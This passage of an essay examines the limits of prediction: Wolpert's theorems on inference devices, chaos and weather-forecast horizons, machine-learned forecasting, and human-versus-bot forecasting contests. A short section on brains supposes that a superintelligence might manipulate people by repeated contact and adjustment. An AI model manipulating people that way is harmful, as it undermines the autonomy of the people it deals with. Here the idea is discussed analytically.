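But forecasts are useful mainly to people who act on them, and acting on a forecast can reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent reviews a driver's terrible record and refuses to insure the car. The agent never announces a prediction, but the driver realises that the agent expects another serious accident, starts to take more care, and so proves the prediction wrong.

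In both poker and war, secret knowledge loses value with use, because each use gives an opponent a chance to notice it. Scriven advises a predictor with a hidden advantage to save it for a very large gain.

An opponent who can't work out the prediction can also choose at random. In Scriven's Cold War example, the Soviet Union chooses one of two American cities to attack, and the United States has a 75% chance of stopping the attack if all its defensive missiles are at the right city. If the choice is random, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time, or 15% of the time with five cities. Better prediction can't improve either figure if the choice is truly random, but a more intelligent defender might design better missiles or prevent the war.

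Even without an opponent, a predictor that acts on its forecast may change what it forecast. Ismael gives the example of a robot that has to avoid moving objects. Whether an object will hit the robot depends on where the robot moves next, so the robot can't finish the forecast without knowing its own decision. Ismael's solution is to treat the decision as open, forecast what would happen after each possible move, and then choose. The robot doesn't need to predict whether it will step left to work out that the object will miss it if it does. Planning therefore doesn't require complete foreknowledge of one's own behaviour.

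One informal argument derives a hard limit on superintelligence from this kind of self-reference. To foresee the long-term results of its actions and steer the future towards its goals, as people often imagine, a superintelligence would also have to predict its own later actions and their consequences. If no system can have a perfect model of itself, there must be a maximum precision for its forecasts of any future that depends on its own reactions. The argument's author has a gut feeling, but no proof, that this limit is much tighter than the limits physics sets on computing, yet still expects a self-improving system to be far more capable than all of humanity combined.

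That concession is reasonable, because people can't model themselves perfectly either. The limit also matters less when the machine's behaviour doesn't affect what it is predicting. A superintelligence could forecast an eclipse without considering its own behaviour, but not a market in which it was the largest trader.

The same author suggests that a world with many agents of similar ability would be harder to predict, which might limit the damage any one of them could do. Lewis and Richardson's analysis partly supports this when the agents are evenly matched, since neither side may be able to finish calculating what the other will do. People facing a system with far more computing power would have less protection. The system might finish predicting their behavior before they could work out its prediction, and they would then have to rely on random choices or on learning the prediction some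 other way.

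## A theorem about every possible knower

The red–green box defeats a predictor only if someone builds the box and gives it the prediction. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, has proved a more general result that needs no special machine. For any device that answers questions about the universe it is part of, there is some question it can't answer correctly, however anyone sets it up. The device could be a thermometer, a supercomputer, a person, or a civilisation with all its instruments.

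In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) starts from a structure that observing, predicting and remembering share. Someone sets up a device to address a question, and the device later gives an answer. For example, an astronomer points a telescope, a forecaster loads data into a computer, and a historian types a query into an archive. The theorem uses only this structure, so it covers the past and present as well as the future.

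### Inference devices

The mathematics begins with a set of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. The laws of physics determine which histories are possible, and we keep only those in which the device exists. The device is part of each history, so two functions of the history can describe it:

- The setup function, *X*, gives the way the device is set up, including the question it is supposed to answer.
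- The conclusion function, *Y*, gives the device's answer, "yes" or "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

A quantity such as tomorrow's weather also has a value in each history. A device *infers* a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that

in every history with *X* = *x*, *Y* is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ

In other words, for each possible value, someone can set up the device so that its answer to "Is this the value?" is certain to be right.

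In the following example, a device answers a question at eleven o'clock about the weather at noon, and there are only four possible histories.

| History | Question (*X*) | Weather at noon | Device's answer (*Y*) | Correct answer to "Is the device's answer 'no'?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Will it rain? | rain | yes | no |
| B | Will it rain? | dry | no | yes |
| C | Will it stay dry? | rain | no | yes |
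| D | Will it stay dry? | dry | yes | no |

Histories A and B have the same setup but different answers because the device can also take a reading, such as the air pressure. The device infers the weather because it gives the right answer about it in all four histories and has a setup for each of the two possible values.

### The proof

Now let the quantity be the device's own answer. This has two possible values, so the device would need one setup for "Is your answer 'yes'?" and one for "Is your answer 'no'?" Either reply to the first question is correct. But to answer the second correctly, the device would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no". No setup can do this, so the device cannot infer its own answer.

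In every row of the table, the last entry is the opposite of the device's answer. We could add histories with a special setup for this question, but the last two entries in each new row would still be opposites.

The proof resembles the liar paradox, in which a Cretan declares that all Cretans are liars. Its question is about the device's own answer, but it can be restated as a question about the outside world. Suppose the world is deterministic and its laws also work backwards, so that different states never merge. We can then sort all possible states of the world at noon into those that follow from the device answering "yes" at eleven and those that follow from it answering "no". If we ask the device at eleven about the future, "Will the world at noon be in the 'no' group?", either answer will be wrong.

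We can also sort the possible states of the world at ten o'clock by the answer they lead to at eleven. The device will then be wrong about the past, even if it has a perfect record of what happened at ten.

The theorem itself doesn't need determinism, which is required only for this translation into other times. Wolpert stresses that the theorem doesn't rely on chaos, quantum theory or the speed of light either. It holds even if the device has unlimited computing power, can solve problems that no ordinary computer program can solve, and has the correct answer in its memory from the start. Tomorrow's newspaper, which a traveller in Gödel's universe might bring home, therefore wouldn't help the device.

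Adding more devices doesn't help either. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) imagines that Laplace builds a second intellect to answer the question his first one can't, then a third, and finally an overseer that passes each question to the intellect that can answer it. But the whole team is also an inference device, so there is a question it can't answer.

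### Two devices that study each other

An earlier version of this work, Wolpert's 2000 preprint *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, needed two computers. Each computer's output states both the question it is answering and the answer. Suppose we want to be able to ask each computer every possible yes-or-no question about the other's output. If one computer has 3 possible outputs, there are 2³ = 8 such questions about it, so the other needs at least 8 outputs. But then there are at least 2⁸ = 256 questions about the second computer, too many for a computer with 3 outputs. However large the computers are, at least one of them can't be asked every question about the other's output.

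The preprint also shows that the computers' accuracy is limited, even on questions they can accept as input. It concludes that nobody can build a computer guaranteed to succeed at "processing information faster than the universe does".

The basic result in the 2007 paper requires only one device, but a further theorem concerns pairs. Two devices are independent here if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Wolpert proves that two independent devices can't infer each other's answers.

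Suppose two independent devices, Alice and Bob, could each correctly answer questions about the other's answer. Alice would have a setup that guarantees she correctly answers "Is Bob's answer 'yes'?", so her answer would always match his. Bob would have a setup that guarantees he correctly answers "Is Alice's answer 'no'?", so his answer would always be the opposite of hers. Because the devices are independent, both setups occur together in some possible history, where their answers would have to be both the same and different.

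The theorem allows Alice to infer Bob's answers if he can't infer hers. It also allows three devices to each infer the next in a circle, as long as their setups are independent only in pairs. If every combination of the three setups is possible, the circle is impossible too.

The ban on mutual inference concerns guaranteed accuracy. It becomes much weaker, "barely true" in Wolpert's words, when devices only have to be right most of the time. Suppose a device scores +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so that guessing averages 0. Wolpert shows that two independent devices can both get as close as we like to a perfect average of 1 when they answer questions about each other. The combinations of setups that produce a clash must be possible, but they can be extremely rare.

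A stricter limit returns if the combination of setups that causes the clash can't be made improbable. If Alice and Bob each have two setups and choose between them by tossing separate fair coins, the product of their average scores can't exceed 1/4. For example, each might always be right about whether the other's answer is "yes" but only guess whether it is "no". Both would then average 1/2, which means being right 75% of the time.

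### At most one deity

Wolpert also defines a stronger ability, similar to how one computer can run another's programs. A device *strongly infers* another if it can put the other into any setup and answer correctly about the result. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are independent.

A device is universal if it can strongly infer every other device on a given list and infer every quantity on the list. There can be at most one universal device. Wolpert calls a device free if the other devices' setups don't restrict its own, and describes this as a limited kind of "free will". At most one free device can predict, observe or remember all the others with complete accuracy. Wolpert jokingly calls these results a "monotheism theorem" because they allow at most one all-knowing being.

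The same computer on Monday and on Tuesday counts as two devices, because each day's setup and answer are facts about a different time. If it is universal on Monday, it can't also be universal on Tuesday. Wolpert also shows that a physical device could be universal only if it had infinitely many possible setups. The joking name for these two results is an "intelligent design theorem". Wolpert has also spoken of a "deism" theorem, because a deity could have had the greatest possible knowledge when the universe began, but not at any later time.

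Even a universal device would not be omniscient. It could not infer its own answer, and it might be able to answer questions about each of the other devices without being able to answer a single question about all of them together.

### What the theorem rules out

If an omniscient mind must be able to answer every question correctly, no mind inside the world is omniscient. The device's "answer" can be a private thought, so keeping the answer secret doesn't avoid the problem, although it works against the red–green box. Even if one part of a mind thinks "no" and another part correctly registers this, we can treat the second part as the one that gives the answer, and ask about its answer instead.

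This conclusion doesn't depend on premises (2) to (4), because the theorem would apply even if messages from the future were possible. The theorem is therefore a better reason than causality to deny that anyone in the world could know everything.

The theorem doesn't refute premise (1), the claim that if intelligence has no upper limit, some level of intelligence answers each question. Under the theorem, each device has a quantity that it can't infer, but the quantity can differ from one device to the next. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* misstates this when it reports that some quantities are beyond every device in the universe. Wolpert also proves that for every quantity there is a device that infers it, though the device is only a pair of mathematical functions and may be impossible to build. In an endless series of better minds,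 each might answer the question that the previous one couldn't and fail on another. Intelligence could then be unbounded in the sense that every level can be exceeded, although no mind in the series knows everything.

The theorem guarantees very few unanswerable questions. Every device has at least one yes-or-no quantity it can't infer, and some devices have exactly one. Wolpert shows that the minimum rises to three if a second, independent device can infer the first, and the two devices' answers are neither always the same nor always opposite.

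A method in the 2007 paper produces such a device. Take four histories again, with rain in A and B and dry weather in C and D, but give the device a different setup in each history. It answers "yes" in D and "no" in the other three. For "Will it rain?" we choose the setup from C, where it is dry, so "no" is correct. For "Will it stay dry?" we choose the setup from A, where it rains, so "no" is correct again. This works for any quantity that varies among A, B and C. The only quantities left have one value in A, B and C and another in D, so they just repeat the device's own answer.

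Few people would call this device knowledgeable, because it answers each question correctly only in a favorable history. Wolpert acknowledges that the definition counts accidentally correct answers. This makes the impossibility result stronger, since a device that fails such an easy test would also fail a harder one. But it also means that inferring a quantity requires much less than knowing it.

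The 2017 paper therefore defines a stricter notion, "physical knowledge", which requires a device to correctly indicate what the value is as well as what it isn't. Some standard theories of knowledge imply that a rock on the moon "knows" whether it is in sunlight, because the rock's temperature depends on the sunlight. Wolpert's definition doesn't, because a rock can't answer questions. It also avoids making every knower logically omniscient. For example, a thermometer might reliably indicate whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees, but give the same "no" at five degrees above freezing and five below. Its readings then don't show in general whether the temperature is above freezing, although ten degrees implies that it is. Even under the stricter definition, every device has some quantity it can never know.

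Scientific American quotes Aaronson as saying that a limit like Wolpert's "always seemed pretty obvious" and that he doubts Laplace would have disagreed. The physicist Philippe Binder takes the result to mean that physicists looking for unified laws can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". This is true if the theory has to settle every fact. But the proof doesn't prevent anyone from discovering all the laws, because it takes them as given and leaves open which of the histories they allow is the real one.

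Wolpert writes that the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because we usually want a device to answer particular questions rather than all possible ones. The theorem doesn't rule out a device that forecasts every eclipse and election correctly, provided its answers don't interfere with those events. People are inference devices too, so the theorem gives no reason to think machines must stay close to the human level.

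### Checking one's own forecasts

Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no agent that works by computation can always find out how far ahead to trust its own predictions.

Ganguly's agent consists of a reasoner, a predictor, and an internal model that partly describes both. Its environment is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. The longest reliable forecast is the longest time for which the predictor's error stays below a fixed tolerance, whatever the starting point. Ganguly claims that a consistent reasoner can't compute this time for every chaotic environment.

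The paper offers a "proof sketch" with three parts. One compares the task to the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no general method can solve. Another uses the shadowing lemma, a result that a slightly inaccurate simulation of a chaotic system can stay close to a true path from a different starting point. Ganguly infers that the agent can't be sure how long the two will stay close. The last part appeals to Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

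These comparisons don't yet amount to a proof. To show that the task is as hard as the halting problem, Ganguly would need a way to turn any program into a chaotic environment in which the length of the longest reliable forecast reveals whether the program stops. The paper doesn't provide one. Its formula for the growth of errors also sets a latest time by which the forecast must fail. An agent that knows the constants in the formula therefore has only a finite time to check, whereas the halting problem is hard because a program may run for ever. The claim might still hold for environments whose constants the agent can't work out, but that would need a separate argument.

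The step from Gödel's theorem has a similar gap. A reasoner that can't prove its own consistency may still be able to prove that a particular forecast will stay accurate for a week. Ganguly says the paper offers no new incompleteness result or limit on chaotic systems, only an account of what the known results imply together.

Even a complete proof would show only that no single method works for every environment. An agent could still calculate its limit in many particular cases, or estimate it by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. The estimate might be wrong for the next forecast, but human forecasters judge their own reliability the same way.

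## Weather and other chaotic systems

Detailed weather forecasts fail within weeks, even though the speed of light hardly restricts forecasters. They fail because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning small differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they change the weather everywhere.

A chaotic system can be deterministic, and Laplace's intellect could predict such a system forever because it has exact data. A forecaster whose data are very slightly wrong will be right for a while and then badly wrong, however well they reason.

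### The prediction horizon

Let δ be the error in the starting data and λ the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is δ*e*^(λ*t*). If Δ is the largest error we can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until the time *T* at which

δ*e*^(λ*T*) = Δ

Dividing by δ and taking natural logarithms gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

*T* is the prediction horizon. For weather, a natural choice of Δ is the error of a guess based on long-run averages. Forecasts beyond *T* are then no better than that guess.

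Suppose that errors grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every two days, so λ is 0.5 per day. If temperature readings are off by 0.1 degrees and we can tolerate an error of 3 degrees, the forecast horizon is 2 × ln 30, or about 7 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend it to 2 × ln 30,000, or about 21 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add another 14 days. Adding a year would require instruments about 10^79 times more accurate.

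*Limits of the Technological Singularity* tests this pattern on a simple chaotic rule that squares the current number and subtracts 1.9 once a second. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is off by a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. With an error a million times smaller, it fails after 74 seconds. According to the paper, even measurements near the Planck length, the smallest distance that physicists think anyone could measure, would make the forecast only 3.14 times as long.

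Weather forecasts approach the long-run average as they reach further ahead. If it rains on 30% of April days in some town, a forecaster who always says 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The best possible forecast for tomorrow scores much lower, but the best possible score rises towards 0.21 for later dates. Premise (2), that nothing available now settles some future events, therefore gradually becomes true as forecasts reach further ahead. Premise (3), that only the future event carries the missing information, is mostly false here, because much of that information exists today in movements of air that nobody has measured finely enough.

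### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uses simple geometry to calculate how far ahead the game can be predicted. In the game, a ball bounces without friction between three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm that are at least *L* = 5 cm apart.

Suppose that the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles the difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time it has travelled to the next disk, it is off course by at least

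2*L* × *d*/*R* = 5*d*

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10^(−10) metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and the ball may then miss the next disk. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out a better aim, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

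The same calculation implies that a machine could predict the ball much further ahead than a person can. If someone can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, their prediction will be off by more than a centimetre after three bounces and by about 6 cm after four. A machine with atomic precision could predict three or four times as many bounces. Heninger agrees that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precise parts might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than people can.

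Outside influences also limit the forecast. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) reports a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the paths of molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions. For idealised billiard balls, the gravity of people standing near the table is enough to spoil a forecast after six or seven collisions.

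### Why better measurements may stop helping

If λ, the rate at which errors grow, is constant, better measurements can extend the forecast horizon without limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere's horizon does have a limit. Large weather systems contain smaller ones, down to individual gusts, and errors in the smaller ones grow faster. More precise measurements therefore leave smaller errors that grow more quickly.

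Some invented numbers show how this could produce a fixed limit. Suppose that an error affecting weather patterns 500 km across takes four days to spread to patterns of 1,000 km. It takes two days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, one day from 125 km to 250 km, and so on, halving each time. However small the error is at first, it reaches 1,000 km within

4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days

Finer instruments would always help a little, but no instrument could extend the forecast of these patterns beyond eight days.

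*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect. In ordinary chaos, a butterfly's wingbeat can also change the future, but a forecaster with enough precision can predict any distance ahead.

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model illustrates why a limit might exist, but it leaves out processes that matter for calculating one, as he later acknowledged.

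### Machine-learned forecasts

Traditional forecasting programs solve the equations that govern moving air. Since about 2022, neural networks have offered an alternative. Developers train them on roughly 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, a network takes its own output as the next input.

These networks now beat the best traditional programs on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation, and leading forecasting centres have begun to use them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that Lorenz and others had doubted this could work. One estimate was that learning to forecast from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of records.

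A standard measure of forecasting skill is the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and forecasters usually treat 0.6 as the minimum for a useful forecast. For Pangu-Weather, a neural network from the Chinese company Huawei, the correlation stays above 0.6 for 9.3 days when it predicts the large-scale pressure pattern about five and a half kilometres up.

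In 2023 Heninger and Johnson wrote that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, because they do worse than a guess from the historical climate. This is roughly true of a single detailed forecast, but such a forecast still contains information. Let *s* be the typical size of a departure from normal weather, and *r* the correlation between predicted and actual departures. If the predicted departures are as large as real ones, the average squared error is 2*s*²(1 − *r*). Always predicting normal weather gives an error of *s*², so the detailed forecast is worse once *r* falls below 0.5. But multiplying every predicted departure by *r* reduces the error to *s*²(1 − *r*²), which is never worse than predicting normal weather. At *r* = 0.4, the error is 1.2*s*² for the detailed forecast, *s*² for predicting normal weather and 0.84*s*² for the scaled forecast.

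Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting points has a similar effect. The estimates below, most of which Vonich and Hakim collected, are based on different tests of skill, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the estimate describes | Days |
|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather's forecasts of the pressure pattern, to a correlation of 0.6 | 9.3 |
| Forecasts outside the tropics, if starting errors were ten times smaller | about 15 |
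| Detailed simulations with tiny starting errors, outside the tropics | 17 |
| The same kind of simulation in the tropics | over 20 |
| Averages of many forecasts | about 23 |

The last figure dates from 2015, so the ten-day statement was already too strong when Heninger and Johnson made it.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent forecasting networks for the butterfly effect. Errors in their forecasts spread to larger scales, but the networks poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors.

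Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both this failure and the networks' accuracy to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of air. They tested the idea on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on the full data. Pangu-Weather shows the same pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time gives the 9.3 days in the table, while the version that moves an hour at a time shows something like the butterfly effect and gives useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

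Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that the networks learn how small movements usually affect large ones without simulating the small movements, and so avoid their fast-growing errors. If they are right, older forecasts fell short of the best possible ones partly because of how they were calculated, and a better method narrowed the gap without better measurements. The atmosphere itself could still have a butterfly effect.

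### A month-long forecast, made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, to test the two-week limit. They asked whether any starting conditions close to the recorded ones would have led to an accurate forecast a month ahead.

Researchers ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how a small change to each starting number would have affected the error. Then they adjusted the starting numbers and repeated the process. They began by fitting the first two days and gradually extended the period.

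They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the adjustments to 32 days of weather, and the resulting forecasts were as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5. The correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in weather data, so better measurements might in principle have produced similar starting conditions.

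Vonich and Hakim infer that large-scale weather is predictable for at least this long, and that small errors may affect it less than Lorenz supposed. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent individual storms, so the result does not show how far ahead those can be predicted.

The method relied on knowing the weather it was supposed to predict. In a chaotic model, fine details of the starting conditions determine what happens weeks later, so adjusting those conditions to fit a month of weather can encode information about that month in them. When Vonich and Hakim averaged all their adjustments and added the average to every forecast, the error fell by only 1–2%, so almost all the improvement came from corrections specific to each date. Nobody has found a way to identify those corrections beforehand. When the researchers started Pangu-Weather from the adjusted conditions, its error after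 four days was 21% lower than usual, while GraphCast's was 62% lower. This implies that many of the adjustments had compensated for GraphCast's faults.

A follow-up supports this reading. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself, rather than the starting conditions, to fit the same weather. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so improvement alone doesn't show whether the error was in the data or the model. They then tested changes to the starting conditions on both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and kept only those that improved both networks' forecasts. This shrank the difference between the two networks' average improvements from 64% to 10%, so the remaining changes are more likely to be real corrections to the data.

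The two-week limit is therefore now less certain, but nobody has yet exceeded it with a real-time forecast of this kind. If the true limit is a month or more, forecasts could improve more than the usual estimate implies.

### Does a short horizon limit intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts low limits on what a superintelligence could do. They define superintelligence more strongly than Bostrom does, as a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that still obeys the laws of physics. Any limit on such a mind would also apply to lesser ones. They argue that extra intelligence soon brings little benefit in a chaotic system, because most predictions about the system can't be made reliable, and plans that depend on those predictions fail too.

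A superintelligence might predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people do. Nobody can say today whether it will rain on a particular date next year, but climate records show how often it rains at that time of year. Even the statistics can be unpredictable if they drift erratically, or if the system can settle into one of several patterns depending on how it starts.

In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence also argued from the limits on prediction that intelligence is limited. According to Sotala's summary in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Lawrence's argument is that beyond a certain point, a mind needs exponentially more resources to examine the growing number of possibilities, while errors in its models accumulate, so further intelligence is of little use.

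Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that humans may not be close to them. The main evidence is a forecasting tournament on world politics, in which the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The best forecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors, since some spent only a few hours a day on all their forecasts.

By the horizon formula, if chaos had set the ordinary forecasters' horizon, tripling it at the same growth rate would have required cubing Δ/δ. If that ratio was 100, the best participants would have needed data 10,000 times more precise, which they can't have had. The ordinary forecasters must therefore have been well short of any limit that chaos imposes. The comparison can't show whether the best ones were close to that limit.

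Sotala also points out that whether a subject is predictable depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition, and became reliable only after meteorologists developed modern theory. Some human behaviour that looks random today might also turn out to be predictable. Small additions to what a forecaster considers can help a lot. In one of Sotala's examples, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less skilled experts named only the first two and relied mostly on ideology.

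### Steering without long forecasts

The 12-bounce limit doesn't lower professional pinball players' scores, because they need to predict only one shot at a time. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the disks, as Heninger describes in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. According to the writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on the essay, professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and they stop mainly because of fatigue. Heninger nevertheless concludes that someone who can't predict what will happen "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well".

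A chaotic system can also be steered by correcting it repeatedly. Suppose a controller measures the system with error δ and corrects it at intervals of τ. Between corrections the error grows to δ*e*^(λτ), which stays below Δ as long as τ is shorter than the prediction horizon *T*. The controller therefore has to predict only as far as the next correction, even if the task lasts for years. If a pinball player could measure the ball to within a millimetre and nudge it before every bounce, an error that grows fivefold each time would never exceed about 5 mm. Without nudges, prediction would fail after 12 bounces even if the player could measure the ball to within the width of an atom.

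Fusion reactors known as tokamaks hold very hot, unstable gas in a magnetic field. Their control systems are not very intelligent, but they adjust the field fast enough to keep the gas in place. A commenter on the pinball essay uses this example to argue that speed, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another.

Other plans do not need a forecast. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay observes that people cope with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. A sound roof works in any weather, and a government can reduce hurricane damage decades ahead by ending insurance subsidies for coastal houses. *The Structure of Opacity* denies that a superintelligence could answer every question, but still expects one to extend prediction horizons and find interventions that work across many possible futures. An agent can also wait for an event and then respond.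 Sotala notes that the best human forecasters showed no ability to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but could predict how governments would react to them.

Another commenter goes further and claims that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer. Because small differences grow, someone who knows the state of the system can direct it with an arbitrarily weak push. But in the formula, a push of size ε grows at the same rate as the measurement error δ. If ε is smaller than δ, the push changes the future, but the person pushing can't predict how. A butterfly might be able to prevent a hurricane by flapping its wings, but nobody could work out when it should flap them. A weak push is useful only if the measurements are even more precise, and if Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, no measurements would be precise enough to choose the weather months ahead with a single push.

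Frequent small pushes can steer a chaotic system without long-range prediction, but they need constant contact with the system. One reply to the claim that such systems can be steered points out that they go off course soon after the controller loses contact. Steering a ball or a reactor is therefore much easier than steering the weather, which would take fine measurements of the whole atmosphere and enough equipment to act on them everywhere.

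According to the same reply, the system may also contain opponents. Even an opponent who isn't clever can cancel the effects of a cleverer agent's interventions by measuring and correcting more often, much as a thermostat offsets the effect of an open window. Opponents can also choose at random, as in Scriven's Cold War example. These defences work best against an agent that acts rarely and from a distance. An agent that is both faster and better informed than its opponents could respond to each of their corrections.

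### Brains and manipulation

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but scientists don't know whether a whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to change what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people, because it could not always predict how they would respond.

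Commenters reply that people are already easy to manipulate, and that human manipulators succeed without predicting anyone's exact thoughts. A swindler only needs to know that enough people will answer a certain kind of letter. Chaos in the brain makes long-term control from a single conversation less plausible, but it gives little protection against someone who keeps talking to the victim and adjusts to each response. One commenter suggests that if a machine's influence depended on continued contact, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free a person from it.

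Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make it much harder, or even impossible, to copy a brain on an ordinary computer. A practical copy would have to simplify each neuron, and if neurons amplify tiny disturbances, a simplified version may never be good enough. Networks trained to predict weather give some reason to doubt this, since they predict a chaotic system better when their training data leave out the small details. A copy could also be intelligent without reproducing one person's exact future thoughts. A commenter argues that people can reliably do improbable things, such as travelling to the moon, so the processes responsible must be regular enough for a computer to use. If those processes need some unpredictability, a random number generator could supply it.

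Another objection is that Heninger and Johnson conflate whether a superintelligence would be omniscient with whether it could far surpass humans. Their calculations answer only the first question.

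## Forecasting contests between people and machines

A ceiling on intelligence supports line (6), the claim that superintelligence is impossible or harmless, only if humans are already near that ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor think humans are near it in forecasting world events such as elections. Researchers can now test this in public contests where people and machines answer the same questions. But no formula gives the irreducible uncertainty of an election, so a contest can only compare forecasters with one another and with what happened.

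### How a contest works

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 AI systems, or "bots", answered 297 questions about the next few months. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Depending on the question, a forecaster gives the probability of a "yes", divides 100% among several answers, or spreads it over a range of numbers. Ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

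A typical bot is a program that collews news and prompts a language model for a forecast. Metaculus enters its own bots, and it instructs the model to consider what will happen if nothing changes, then describe one way the answer could turn out to be "no" and one way it could be "yes", and finally state a probability.

Metaculus compares the two sides with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

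100 × ln(*b*/*h*)

where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened, and *h* is the probability the human Pros gave to it. A negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%. If it happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, the bots gave 30% to what happened and the Pros only 20%, so the bots score +41. If the true chance is 80%, the bots will lose by 2.6 points on average. Like the Brier score, this score rewards forecasters for stating the true probability.

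Each side competes as a team. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities, so one wild guess has little effect. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky on them.

### The results in 2026

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the Pros for each round.

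| Round | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The teams could still differ in skill. In spring, plausible values for the bots' true average ranged from −4.87 to +2.37, so either side could have been slightly better.

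Individually, the best people are still ahead. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, although nine had done so in spring.

Machines have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025) reports that the best AI system came eighth in summer 2025, on 60 questions. An AI system came third in spring 2026. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that one then won the summer Cup, the first AI system to win any season. Another took second place, according to the news agency AFP. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that season, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026).

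The Cup result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a season has only about fifty questions and the winner of a large field has usually been lucky as well as skilful. Alexander notes that only two of the spring top ten were doing as well partway through the summer.

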